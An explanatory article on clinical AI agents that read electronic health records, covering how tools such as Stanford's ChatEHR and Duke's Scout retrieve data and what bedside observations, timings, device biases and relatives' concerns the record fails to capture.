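# Clinical AI agents that work only from digital data: what they can know, how they are instructed and how their errors are found

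## What a clinical AI agent is and how it receives information

A clinical AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, that a developer or hospital has given instructions, patient data and software tools to carry out a multi-step task in patient care. It might summarize a patient's history before a visit, or screen a ward's charts for people who could move to a less intensive unit. The agent works only from encoded data, meaning text, numbers, images or sound that a person or device has put into a form a computer can process, and much of what a clinician notices at the bedside is never encoded.

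Most of the data comes from the electronic health record ("the record"), the hospital's or clinic's digital file on a patient. It holds clinicians' notes, measurements, orders for drugs and tests, results and messages.

### The parts of an agent

On its own, a language model only turns one text into another. In *Agentic artificial intelligence in medicine and biomedical research*, a primer for clinicians, Kantor (2026) distinguishes the model from the harness, the software that runs it. The harness assembles the model's input text, passes the model's requests to other programs, enforces permissions and keeps the logs. It does no reasoning, but it strongly affects what the model can do, so two hospitals running the same model in different harnesses can get different answers about the same patient.

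The model's input includes the system prompt, which is the standing instructions that the developer or hospital gives the model before a user types anything. It also includes pieces of the record, selected in a step called retrieval. Tools are programs the model can use while it works, such as a database search or a calculator. Permissions determine which files the agent may open and whether it may only read or may also draft, order or send. A human user usually reads the output and decides what to do with it. Configuration means everything that people set around the model: the system prompt, data sources, time range, triggers, alert thresholds, permissions and model version.

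Tools are the least familiar of these parts. In *EHR-MCP*, Masayoshi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) connected GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that is now well out of date, to the record database at Keio University Hospital in Tokyo through a set of custom search tools. They gave the model six tasks from the infection control team's daily work, without telling it which search to run for each. It consistently chose and ran the right searches, although the test covered only eight patients.

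### One request, from question to reader

Stanford Medicine's ChatEHR is a good example because its builders have described most of the steps, mainly in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026). Suppose a doctor has just taken over a patient's care and wants a summary of the patient's history.

The doctor opens a ChatEHR tab inside the patient's record. The login and the patient's identity carry over automatically, according to Stanford HAI's *How To Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* (2025). The doctor first chooses from a menu which kinds of data to load and from what period. A chat window then opens for the question.

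The software now fetches the data, mostly in FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard format for exchanging health data between computer systems. In FHIR, a potassium result has labelled fields for what the laboratory measured, the value, the unit, the time and the patient. Before adopting FHIR, Stanford's engineers used the hospital's reporting database, which updates only overnight, and then tried to merge it with live messages, but this proved hard to maintain. Some data, including referral records and information about organ transplants, still arrives in other formats.

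Each model has a context window, which limits how many tokens (pieces of words) it can take in at once. About a third of ChatEHR queries in the first three months had fewer than 120,000 tokens, which is about the length of a novel. Shah Lab's *ChatEHR* page puts the largest records at twenty million tokens. The platform chooses a model based on the token count. If the record exceeds that model's window, the platform splits it into chunks and processes them in parallel, so no single pass covers the whole history.

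The model then writes its summary. Most answers arrived in under 20 seconds, and assembling the record took most of the time in the slow ones. About three-quarters of sessions consisted of one question and one answer, and only about 5% of users ever clicked the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Yet in a sample of 719 summaries from autumn 2025, Shah and colleagues found an average of 2.33 statements per summary that the record either did not contain or contradicted, though half the summaries had at most one. Newer models may well do better.

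*Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Scout, a similar tool with different design choices, built by Duke University's health system. Scout searches a single patient's notes, laboratory results, medications, and pathology and imaging notes in several steps and attaches a citation to every claim. Clicking a citation opens the source note or data point, so the reader can check the claim without searching the chart. Users also choose a time range. Until spring 2026 they could search a patient's entire history, at a median cost of $1.51 per task, compared with $0.13 for a 30-day search. Between May and July Duke phased out that option and replaced it with a two-year window, so the same question about the same patient could draw on decades fewer notes in August than in May.

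ChatEHR can also run without a question from a doctor. It has what Stanford calls automations, fixed prompts that the software applies to groups of patients on a schedule or after a trigger. By Shah Lab's count, these and other programmed requests make up 60% of the platform's use. One automation screens 600 charts to find the 10 to 40 patients who may be eligible for inpatient hospice care. If it misses an eligible patient, that patient may never come to anyone's attention.

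Suppose the doctor's summary leaves out a severe reaction to penicillin, and the patient gets penicillin. To locate the fault, we can ask what information the system could get, what it was instructed to do, and who could notice the error. If the only mention of the reaction is in a note from three years ago and the search went back two years, the model could not have included it. If the note did reach the model, the system prompt may have asked only for current problems. A family doctor who has treated the patient for twenty years might notice the omission at once, but a night doctor who opened the summary because there was no time to go through the chart probably would not. The repair depends on the fault, since a better model cannot use a note that the search never retrieved, and searching further back will not correct a badly worded instruction.

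### Scores, chatbots and the quarrel over "agent"

Hospitals used AI long before language models, mainly as predictive models. These take a fixed set of inputs, such as heart rate, temperature and white cell count, and return a number, such as the risk of sepsis. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, describe such models as built for one predefined input, endpoint and clinical setting. A chatbot replies in text to whatever the user types. An agent works through a series of steps, and the result of one step shapes the next.

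The number of steps an agent takes affects how hard its work is to check. Kantor points out that a chatbot's answer comes from a single run of the model, while an agent's output may rest on dozens, hundreds or thousands of runs that the user often never sees. An early mistake affects every later step. Real products mix the types of system. For example, a sepsis score can trigger an agent that drafts a message to the ward. Baydili and colleagues treat the types as capabilities that one system can combine.

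The field has not agreed on what separates an agent from a chatbot. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Healthcare AI agents, explained*, Nigam Shah, Stanford Health Care's chief data scientist and first author on the ChatEHR paper, says an agent only has to take some action, such as creating a summary for someone to review. *Artificial intelligence agents in healthcare research* (Njei, Al-Ajlouni and colleagues, 2026) uses a much stricter definition, in which an agent plans, keeps track of intermediate results, calls outside tools and corrects itself in a loop. It excludes chatbots and simple retrieval. Ardic (2026) also includes planning and tools in the definition but considers memory optional.

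The choice of definition changes how large the field appears to be. Njei and colleagues searched the literature up to December 2025 and included 43 studies. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare*, searched only up to October 2025 but included 223, requiring just one of four agent-like properties. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in medicine*, used a similarly broad test, searched up to July 2026 and provisionally counted 557. The later search date explains part of Fan and colleagues' higher count. It cannot explain why Xu and colleagues found five times as many studies as Njei and colleagues, since their search ended earlier, although the two teams also used different databases.

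ChatEHR's chat window would probably fail the strict test, since the user picks the data and the model answers from it. Scout is more likely to pass because it searches in several rounds. The loose sense is more useful for patient safety, because a summary that omits the penicillin reaction is just as dangerous whether or not the software planned its own searches.

### How widely hospitals and doctors use these tools

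The best national figures come from the United States. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) uses a survey of 2,203 hospitals that ran from April to October 2025. Of these, 81% used some form of AI and 77% used generative AI, the kind that produces new text. The figure for generative AI was 32% the year before, but that seems to have counted only tools integrated with the patient record. The 2025 figure for integrated tools was 61%, nearly double the earlier figure.

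The most common use, at 73% of hospitals, was ambient documentation, in which software records the conversation during a visit and drafts the clinical note. The next most common, at 70%, was predicting inpatients' course or risks, a task long done with scores, and 54% used AI for clinical decision support. Uses closer to the penicillin example were less common. AI generated messages to patients at 42% of hospitals, generated discharge summaries at 34%, and summarized charts for the handover between nurses at 33%. About a third had a chatbot for patients.

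The American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* reports that 81% of US physicians used AI professionally in 2026, up from 38% in 2023, mostly to summarize medical research and document care. The exact figure is uncertain, because TechTarget's *Data privacy, AI safety assurances key to physician adoption of AI* gives 72% for the association's 2026 survey. In *Artificial intelligence in rheumatology and paediatric rheumatology*, an international survey of rheumatologists, 86.7% of respondents had used AI in practice or research, but only 6.1% had used it for decision support.

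None of these surveys counts agents separately, and the evidence on them is patchier. At the end of 2025, HIT Consultant's *KLAS Releases 2025 Healthcare AI Update* (2025) reported that only one of the organizations interviewed by the research firm KLAS was using "agentic AI". Becker's Hospital Review, however, describes a South Carolina health system, MUSC Health, where agents complete 40% of prior authorizations (requests for an insurer's approval) without human involvement. Disagreement over what "agent" means probably explains some of this difference.

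Record-reading assistants have spread quickly since then. ChatEHR went from 1,075 trained users in its first three months to more than 3,400 active users by July 2026. Duke opened Scout to its whole health system in July as well, and 1,768 people started using it in the next 29 days. In September, OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) announced a link between ChatGPT and records held in Epic, the leading record system in US hospitals, so a hospital no longer has to build such a tool itself.

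### The channels

These uses draw on different kinds of data, each with its own gaps. Ambient documentation starts from audio, a discharge summary draws on notes and test results, and a home-monitoring service may have little more than a wristband's readings.

| Channel | What it carries | What it cannot carry |
|---|---|---|
| Typed notes | The history over years, examination findings, the clinician's reasoning | Anything the writer did not notice, ask about or write down |
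| Coded results and orders | Exact values, doses and dates | Whether the patient took the drug; often, why someone ordered the test |
| Patient messages | The patient's own account, between visits | How the patient looks; symptoms the patient does not think to mention |
| Voice | The words and, if the system keeps the sound, tone and breathlessness | Appearance and gesture; a transcript loses the tone as well |
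| Images | What was in view at that moment | Touch, temperature, smell, and whatever lay outside the frame |
| Wearables | Pulse, movement or glucose over days and weeks | What the person was doing or feeling; hours when the device was off |

Information that reaches an agent can still be hard to use. In an example of typed notes from Xu and colleagues, a family doctor records forgetfulness, a neurologist five years later records the wife's report that the patient has been getting lost, and a psychiatrist three years after that notes apathy. Each entry could mean little alone, so an agent has to find all three, put them in order and connect them. Such signs are often sparse and scattered over years of records. Wearables pose a different problem, because someone has to turn a question into a calculation before the raw signal can be used to answer it. For "Am I getting more fit recently?",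 one system that Xu and colleagues describe selects three months of activity data, calculates the average running speed for each week and fits a trend line. This method would give a poor answer for someone who had switched from running to swimming.

An agent may also seem to have access to scans when it doesn't. ChatEHR's data types include diagnostic reports, and Scout searches imaging notes. In both cases the model receives a specialist's written description of the scan, and if the specialist overlooked a shadow on the lung, the description won't mention it.

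## Listing what the patient's record leaves out

The kind of loss that happened with the overlooked shadow on the lung can affect almost everything in the record. Something happens in a patient's body, someone notices it, a person or device measures it, someone writes it down, a clerk or program turns it into a code, and a database stores the result. A fact can drop out or change at any step, and the agent gets only what the database stores.

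Abraham Verghese, a professor of medicine at Stanford, calls the patient in the computer the "iPatient". Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) connects the idea to the history of the electronic record, which became a tool more for billing than for care. *The Value of the Physical Examination in Modern Medicine* (Verghese and McGee, 2025) describes students who arrive on the wards and find that the work revolves around this virtual patient. A doctor who doubts the record can go to the bedside and look, but an agent cannot, so its designers need to know in advance what the record leaves out.

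### Noticing

*The decline of clinical skills* describes an elderly woman who spoke no English and reached a hospital ward at 5:30 one morning with a "fever of unknown origin". The resident and the student examined her in the dark. At seven, another doctor turned on the light, asked her in Spanish why she had come, and learned that her right leg hurt. A skin infection was visible under the covers. An agent reading her chart at 6:30 would have found a fever with no recorded cause, and might sensibly have suggested a long list of tests.

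Many signs of disease go unrecorded unless someone is close enough to see, smell or feel them. Verghese and McGee list dozens. Fruity breath can indicate diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, and a wound infected with *Pseudomonas* bacteria can smell of grapes. A patient with swollen feet may leave their shoelaces untied, and one with gout may cut the toe out of a shoe. Nerve damage in the legs can cause a stamping walk that gets worse in the dark. Some diseases, including Parkinson's, have no definitive laboratory test or scan, so a record could hold every possible test result and still lack the diagnosis.

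In *Inadequacies of Physical Examination as a Cause of Medical Errors*, Verghese, Charlton and colleagues (2015) collected doctors' accounts of 208 oversights in physical examination. Of these, 63% happened because no one performed the relevant examination. In another 14% the doctor found the sign but misread it, and in 11% the doctor missed it or did not look for it. The oversights led to a missed or delayed diagnosis in 76% of cases and absent or late treatment in 42%. Most came to light within five days, but 66 took longer. Typically, two doctors had missed the same finding.

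These percentages describe the errors that doctors remember and choose to report. According to Stanford Health Care's *The Importance of the Physical Exam*, the surveys went to 5,000 physicians, so the 208 accounts cannot show how common such errors are. Doctors also disagree about how much examination is worthwhile. Rodman and Warnock argued in 2021 that routinely examining hospital patients every day is a waste of time, while a reply on MDedge calls the practice worth celebrating. Still, Verghese and colleagues point out that reviewing charts is a poor way to find these errors. This matters for any agent used to audit care, because the chart of a patient whom nobody examined properly can look much like any other.

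### Measuring

The decision to take a measurement is itself informative. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) studied all 669,452 patients whom two Boston hospitals treated over a year in 2005 and 2006. For each of 272 common laboratory tests, they compared how well the result and the timing alone predicted whether a patient would be alive three years later. Timing meant the hour, the day of the week and how long it had been since the last test of the same kind. Both predictions took account of age, sex and race. Timing or results improved the prediction for 174 tests, and for 118 of those (68%) timing did better than the result.

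The white blood cell count, which often rises during an infection, shows why. Of patients with a normal count at 4 am, 85.4% were alive three years later, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high one. Doctors rarely test people in the middle of the night unless they are worried, so the hour of the test partly reflects how worried the doctor was. Early-morning tests are mostly for inpatients, which explains part of the difference, but Agniel and colleagues found that the setting did not explain all of it.

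A summary that reports a white cell count as "normal" without the time of the test may omit the more informative part of the entry. But timing is also easy to misread. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes a daily rhythm in the blood sugar of critically ill patients that researchers attributed to the body clock. Later work traced at least part of the rhythm to staff testing sicker patients more often.

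The amount of data also varies with illness. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anesthesia. Patients with life-threatening disease had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients, and medication orders on nearly seven times as many. A patient with a thin record may therefore be healthy, or may be unable to get to a doctor. People often treat a blank as a normal result, which it may not be. *Assessing the performance of paediatric early warning scores*, a study at a British children's hospital, left out observations that lacked the core measurements and assumed that other missing values were normal. That assumption may be workable in research, but it is a risky default for an agent advising on one child.

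Devices add errors of their own. A pulse oximeter is a clip that estimates blood oxygen by shining light through a finger. In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) tested five models that England's National Health Service had given to COVID patients for use at home. They compared the readings with blood samples from 903 critically ill adults in 24 intensive care units. epocrates' *Pulse oximeters overestimate oxygen levels in patients with darker skin* (2026) gives the average overestimate as 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points. Even an error this small can matter, because treatment decisions often depend on a cut-off. In patients with darker skin, the devices were up to 35 percentage points more likely to show a reading above 94% when the true value was 92% or lower. Martin said in a statement from the University of Plymouth that every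 oximeter is different, so a correction based on skin tone alone would not work. An agent would also need to know which device produced the reading, and records may not include that.

Even an accurate number can mislead. Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues (2021), in *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*, learned from nurses that a patient's oxygen reading can stay normal while the patient gets worse, because the nurse keeps turning up the oxygen supply. The nurse may explain this in a comment, but the comment is easily lost among thousands of other entries.

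### Writing it down

A nurse who takes a blood pressure at six may not reach a computer until eight. An agent that runs at seven won't see the reading. If the software records eight as the time of the reading, every later reader will see events in the wrong order. The remedy is to store both times and give both to the agent.

Electronic notes can also describe examinations that never took place. Verghese and McGee blame templates, drop-down boxes and cut-and-paste, which make it easy to suggest that an examination was complete and to bill for it. They cite accounts of oversights in which the chart suggested a full examination but the actual one was cursory or absent. A template that fills in "gait normal" for a patient nobody has seen walk is worse than a blank, because a blank might prompt someone to check.

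Copied text can also be out of date. "Lungs clear" may be true on Monday and false by Thursday, when a doctor pastes it into a new note. Copying can also make one examination look like several, because an agent that finds "lungs clear" in five notes may treat them as five examinations that agree. Identical wording across several days suggests copying and is easy for software to detect. The agent should count such a passage once, with the date on which it first appeared.

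Patient records often leave out relatives' concerns. In *Patients', Relatives' and Healthcare Professionals' Experiences and Perceptions of Raising Concerns*, only one of 12 hospital patients who had seriously deteriorated had a relative's concern documented in the notes. Such concerns can be important. In *Parents as First Responders*, a mother recalls refusing to take her daughter home because something seemed wrong, shortly before the child's heart stopped.

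The design of a form can decide whether anyone records a concern like hers. At the British children's hospital, the basic warning score had a field for the nurse's concern, but it prompted staff to record the parents' concern only once the score had reached 3. By then the measurements were already abnormal, and an early warning from a parent was least needed.

A hospital service in Melbourne added a place in the record for parents' answers to the question "Are you worried your child is getting worse?" Staff had to ask it before every set of vital signs after triage, as the service's team explains in InSight+ (2025). HealthDay's *Caregiver concern can be key to identifying critical illness in hospitalized children* (2025) reports the results for 73,845 emergency visits. Parents answered yes 4.7% of the time. According to Monash University's *A parent's intuition for their child's health is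 hard to beat*, their worry was as strongly linked to serious illness as abnormal vital signs were. Yet even though staff were required to ask, only 24,239 of the visits, about a third, had even one recorded answer.

### Coding and storing

A code replaces a description with an entry from a fixed list. Agniel and colleagues point out that the date on a diabetes code is the date of the diagnosis, while the disease may have begun years earlier. An agent that counts from the first code will usually underestimate how long a patient has had diabetes. The choice of code may depend more on what an insurer will pay for than on why the patient came.

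*Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records* (Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues, 2011) compared carefully checked data on a group of pneumonia patients with the results of a simple search of the electronic record. The two mostly agreed, but wrong codes in a minority of cases substantially changed the calculated death rate.

Patients use several hospitals, and Weber, Adams and colleagues (2017), in *Biases introduced by filtering electronic health records*, warn that the data from any one of them may lack critical events. Even a death can be missing, which makes the patient look like someone who stopped coming to appointments. *An evaluation of the impact of missing deaths on overall survival analyses* examines a database built from the records of lung cancer patients. Among the patients whose deaths it lacked, 39% had their last recorded activity within a month of dying, and 74%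 within four months.

### What an unrecorded worry is worth

*Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children* (Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, 2012) provides numbers for estimating how much one missing observation can matter. In 2004, family doctors and community pediatricians in Flanders recorded separately, for each child with a sudden illness, whether the history and examination suggested something serious and whether they had a gut feeling that something was wrong, even if they did not know why. An answer of "unsure" counted as a yes.

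The most useful group for this purpose is the 3,369 children whose illness the doctors had judged not to be serious:

| | Later in hospital with a serious infection | No serious infection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gut feeling present | 2 | 44 | 46 |
| Gut feeling absent | 4 | 3,319 | 3,323 |
| Total | 6 | 3,363 | 3,369 |

If an agent reads the notes of one of these children and they contain only the reassuring assessment, the best estimate of the risk is 6 in 3,369, or 0.18%. If the doctor also wrote "something is wrong", the estimate is higher. Doctors had that feeling for 2 of the 6 seriously ill children (33%) and 44 of the 3,363 others (1.3%), so it was about 25.5 times as common among the seriously ill. This ratio is called the likelihood ratio, and it multiplies the odds. Here it raises them from 6 to 3,363, or about 1 to 560, to about 1 to 22, a probability of 4.3%.

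The missing remark therefore makes the agent's estimate about 24 times too low for that child. If the agent had a record of the gut feeling, a rule that sends any child with a risk above 1% for a second opinion would pick up all 46 children, including the two who had a serious infection. Without that record, the rule would pick up none of them. The absence of a gut feeling is much less informative, lowering the risk only to 0.12%.

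The uncertainty is large because there were only six seriously ill children. The 95% confidence interval for the likelihood ratio is 7.9 to 82, which puts the child's risk between about 1.4% and 13%, with the lower figure still nearly eight times the original estimate.

Part of the gut feeling came from things a doctor could have written down. The strongest everyday influence was a parent's concern that this illness was different from earlier ones, which multiplied the odds of a gut feeling by about 36. Drowsiness and not laughing also contributed, while temperature did not. But all the features on the researchers' forms together explained only about a third of the variation in gut feeling. One five-year-old in the study had a temperature of 36.9°C and a working diagnosis of a stomach virus and a cold. The doctor noted that the child was drowsy and did not laugh, and the doctor had a gut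 feeling that something was wrong. The child turned out to have a bacterial infection of the lymph vessels.

Other studies are less favorable to gut feelings. *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling* followed 8,394 children with coughs and respiratory infections at 244 English practices. Doctors' gut feelings were associated with findings such as pallor, wheezing and fast breathing, but no longer predicted which children would come back sicker once the researchers adjusted for other factors. *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, which studied feverish children, also found that doctors' gut feelings had limited value, especially among trainees. However, a doctor's sense that a child was fine helped rule out serious bacterial infection.

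The Belgian and English results may be compatible, because Van den Bruel and colleagues tested what a gut feeling adds to a doctor's overall verdict of "not serious", while the English study tested what it adds to a detailed list of findings. If so, the 24-fold error applies to a chart that contains little more than the verdict, and careful notes on how the child looked and breathed would supply much of what the gut feeling adds. The English study covered a narrower range of illnesses, so it cannot show that a full list of findings would make the feeling redundant in every sick child.

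### Worry that leaks into the data

Some of what nurses notice at the bedside reaches the record even when nobody writes it down, because a worried nurse tends to check the patient more often and each check leaves an entry. *Piloting a Nurse-Led Critical Care Outreach Service* cites a review of what makes nurses worry, including changes in breathing, agitation, an unexpected course of illness, and being convinced that something is wrong without being able to say why.

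CONCERN, an early warning system that Rossetti and colleagues developed, uses these traces. It mostly ignores the values of the vital signs and tracks how often nurses record them, whether they do so at unusual hours, whether they add comments, and whether they withhold a scheduled drug. It also searches nursing notes for content such as general expressions of concern. Rossetti and colleagues used records from two hospital systems to compare it with two standard scores based on vital signs. In a statistical model that included all three scores, a high-risk CONCERN score, compared with a low-risk one, was associated with 6.7 times the hazard of death, cardiac arrest, sepsis or an emergency such as an unplanned transfer to intensive care. The hazard ratios for the other two scores were 1.7 and 1.6. A high CONCERN score 48 hours before such an event was about as informative as a high score on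 the others 6 hours before.

A year-long trial then randomly assigned hospital units to use the system or not. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports that among more than 60,000 patients, those on units with CONCERN had a risk of death over 35% lower and went home more than half a day sooner. They were also about 25% more likely to move to intensive care. The extra transfers could explain part of the benefit if they came early enough to help, but a hospital would have to plan for them.

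CONCERN is strong evidence that a computer can recover some of what nobody writes down. But its score can show only that a nurse is worried, not why, so someone still has to go and ask. The score also depends on nurses choosing when to chart. If automatic monitors took over recording vital signs, or an agent ordered blood tests on a fixed schedule, an entry at 4 am would no longer mean that a person was concerned. Automation could therefore erase a signal that other software relies on, and a hospital should check for this before it changes how staff collect data.

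### Does an agent need a body?

Some philosophers would argue that a system without a body cannot understand a patient, however good its data. They draw on what Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot fully put into words. For example, an experienced doctor recognizes a sick child much as anyone recognizes a face. If the doctor cannot state this knowledge, they argue, nobody can write it into a record for a model to use. Hubert Dreyfus added that people acquire such skills by living and acting in a body, so a computer could not acquire them from text.

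The Belgian study supports part of this argument, since the doctors' unexplained feelings carried information and most of what produced them was not on the forms. But it also shows a weakness in the argument, because a doctor who cannot explain a feeling can still report it by ticking a box. That tick alone moved the estimated risk from 0.18% to 4.3%, and software can do this calculation as well as a colleague can. In the CONCERN trial the nurses did not even have to tick a box, and KMWorld's *Tacit knowledge contributes to better hospital patient outcomes* presents the result as a success for tacit knowledge. In both studies, clinicians' judgments could be passed on without the skill that produced them.

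Remote doctors are another difficulty for the argument. A doctor on the telephone cannot touch or see the patient, but few people would conclude that the doctor understands nothing. A defender of the argument can reply that this doctor has examined thousands of people in person and uses that experience to interpret a remark like "she's just not herself". Van den Bruel and colleagues cite evidence that gut feeling depends above all on knowing what is normal. A language model has processed a great many descriptions of healthy children but has never observed one in person.

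Researchers could test whether that matters by giving an agent and an experienced doctor the same charts, without letting either see the patients. If having a body helps only with collecting information, a good enough agent should match the doctor. If it also helps with interpreting information, the doctor should do better, particularly where the notes describe how a patient looks, moves or feels. Neither the Belgian study nor the CONCERN trial made this comparison. The result would show only how well the agent interprets charts, and even an agent with a perfect grasp of medicine would have missed the infected leg in the dark room.

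Engineers can add cameras, microphones and wearables, which help with some findings, but an examination involves more than sensing. To test for heart failure, a doctor presses on the abdomen, watches the veins in the neck, and uses the result to decide what to examine next. An agent could guide a nurse through those steps, but it would depend on the nurse to carry them out. Better data would also not replace what Verghese and McGee describe as a ritual that builds trust, in which patients let a stranger touch them and reveal things they may not tell their spouse.

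The strong claim, that understanding requires a body, is therefore unproven. There is much better support for the weaker claim that an agent depends on a person or device that was with the patient and detected the right thing.

### Gaps that engineering can and cannot close

Ordinary software changes can remedy many of these losses. A hospital can store the time of measurement separately from the time of entry, show the oxygen supply next to the oxygen reading, and mark copied text. It can include fields for nurses' and relatives' worries in every patient's record, before any score has risen. It can record "not examined" separately from "normal". It can also import records from other hospitals, though the records of patients who have used several will probably still have gaps.

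Better hardware can reduce device bias. *Experimental Pulse Oximeter Accurate Regardless Of Skin Tone, Researchers Say* (Thompson, 2026) describes an oximeter from Tufts University that its developers say reads accurately on any skin tone. It is still experimental, and patients already have older devices at home, so an agent will have to deal with biased readings for years.

Smell, touch and general appearance are harder to record. Engineers may build sensors for some of them, but someone must still decide to point a sensor at a particular patient's leg. Measuring everything in everyone would avoid that decision, but it would be very expensive and cause many false alarms.

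No engineering can recover an observation that nobody made at the time. Examining the woman's leg at seven cannot show what it looked like at midnight. The starting date of a disease that went unnoticed for years is usually lost too, and so is anything a patient decides not to tell. The reasons behind a feeling that the doctor could not explain are lost once the doctor has forgotten the child. In these cases an agent can at most point out the gap, for example by writing "no examination of the legs recorded" instead of writing nothing.

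### An inventory

A team can build its own list by starting from the agent's task and writing down every finding that would change the decision. For each finding, it then asks who perceives it, whether and how late it reaches the record, and how reliable it is. Kappa is a useful measure of reliability. It measures agreement between two observers beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The kappa values below come from Verghese and McGee. Radiologists agree only fairly to moderately on whether a chest X-ray shows an infiltrate, the kind of shadow that pneumonia causes, so these values do not show that bedside signs are always less reliable than images.

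The entries under "Recorded?" and "How late?" are starting assumptions for a hospital ward or clinic. Charting habits differ, so a team should check the entries against a sample of its own charts and ask the staff who cared for those patients what the charts leave out.

| Finding | Who perceives it | Recorded? | How late? | How reliable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallor, drowsiness, a child who does not laugh | Nurse, doctor, relative | Sometimes, in free text | Minutes to hours | Useful, but observers describe it differently |
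| "Something is wrong" | Nurse, doctor | Rarely in words; indirectly, through extra charting | Extra charting starts early; words may never come | Likelihood ratio 25.5 in one study of children; little added value in two others |
| A relative's worry | Parent, partner, carer | Rarely, unless staff must ask | Often never | In children, as strongly linked to serious illness as abnormal vital signs |
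| Smell of breath or wound | Anyone close by | Seldom | Next note, if at all | A clue that needs a test to confirm it |
| Way of walking | Anyone who sees the patient walk | Sometimes; "normal" may come from a template | Hours to days | Good only if someone watched |
| Skin under clothes or covers | Whoever undresses the patient | Only if someone looked | Up to five days in most reported oversights | Often clear once someone looks |
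| Raised neck veins | Doctor | In the examination note | Hours | Kappa 0.08 to 0.71 |
| Neck veins when the doctor presses the abdomen | Doctor | Only if the doctor did the test | Hours | Kappa 0.92 |
| Infiltrate on a chest X-ray | Radiologist | Yes, in the report | Hours | Kappa 0.38 to 0.58 |
| Oxygen reading | Device | Yes | Minutes, or hours if typed by hand | Can read too high in darker skin; extra oxygen can hide decline |
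| Laboratory result | Laboratory | Yes, if someone ordered the test | Usually hours | Value usually sound; the order and its timing also reflect suspicion |
| Start of a long-term disease | Patient, if anyone | As the date of diagnosis | Months to years | Poor |
| Care or death elsewhere | Other hospitals, family | Often missing | Weeks, or never | A silent record proves nothing |

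## Choosing which parts of the record reach the model

A fact can be correctly recorded in the database and still not reach the model, because retrieval may leave it out. The summary the doctor gets may look much the same whether the software loaded two notes or two thousand.

In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians at UC San Diego Health try a summary tool from Epic in August and September 2024. The tool ran on the original GPT-4, and its input and output together could not exceed 8,192 tokens. One physician complained that this limit had restricted a summary to only two notes. The physicians wrote comments on 147 summaries. In those comments, reviewers counted 46 instances of missing information and 27 of technical limits such as this one, but only 5 of hallucinated or wrong information.

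Current models accept far more text, so that limit no longer applies. But accepting more text would not have prevented every omission. One summary omitted the fact that the patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, even though this was in one of the notes the tool had summarized.

### What the settings leave out

Selection usually starts with types of data. Epic's 2024 tool used hospital discharge summaries and notes by emergency and outpatient physicians, so a laboratory result could appear in its output only if one of those documents included it. ChatEHR offers seven types: notes, medication orders, other orders, diagnostic reports, laboratory results, procedure notes and records from outside hospitals. Shah and colleagues report that a third of sessions used all seven.

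Leaving out part of the record is often sensible, since answering a question about last night's potassium does not require ten years of procedure notes. But the doctor has to guess where the answer is stored before asking. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the right data takes skill and that most of their users were still new to this kind of software.

Outside records arrive through a health information exchange, a network that hospitals use to share data. More than half of ChatEHR sessions included them. In one case, Stanford's pathologists had applied almost 70 stains to a lymph node biopsy and could identify only a malignant tumor of uncertain type. ChatEHR found another institution's diagnosis, a rare form of squamous cell carcinoma, which it would not have found if the user had not selected the outside records. This finding led the team to consult specialists in skin pathology,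 who reached a definitive diagnosis.

After Stanford added outside records, users immediately expected scanned documents as well. A scan is a picture of a page, so a faxed letter from a cardiologist may reach the model only as a file name and a date unless software converts it to text or the model can process images. Duke's Scout accepts uploaded PDFs, which helps when the doctor already knows that the letter exists.

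A time range is the least selective filter, since it removes an old severe drug reaction as readily as an old cold. Copied text happens to help, because an allergy that doctors paste into every new note stays inside any time range. The facts most likely to be lost are those that doctors have stopped repeating, such as a bad reaction to an anesthetic in a patient who has not needed surgery since.

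The data an agent sees may also stop short of the present. At Keio University Hospital, the database that Masayoshi and colleagues connected to GPT-4.1 copies the patient record once a day. An agent using it at 5 p.m. could be missing everything recorded since the last copy, including a blood culture that turned positive at noon. Stanford gave up its nightly database for this reason. An agent advising on tonight's antibiotics needs live data, although a daily copy is enough for counting last month's infections.

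### When the record is too long

Many records are very long even after filtering. ChatEHR processed 19 billion tokens in its first 23,000 sessions, or roughly 800,000 per session. Shah Lab's figures for July 2026 work out to about 900,000 per session. Running the models still cost only $0.16 per query on average.

Delay is the larger drawback. Answers about large records took up to 50 seconds, and assembling the record took two-thirds of that time. Stanford HAI describes the system's response times as "sub-second", which may be true of one step but not of the whole request. For the most complex patients, assembly took more than 95% of the response time, so a faster model would barely shorten the wait. Preparing the record in advance would help more, but the agent would then miss any data added afterwards.

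When a record is too long, ChatEHR splits it and processes the pieces in parallel. According to Stanford HAI, each model call handles one kind of data, such as medications, laboratory results or procedures, and the software then combines the answers. This works well for a question like "Has this patient ever had a stroke?", because one call that finds a stroke is enough to answer yes.

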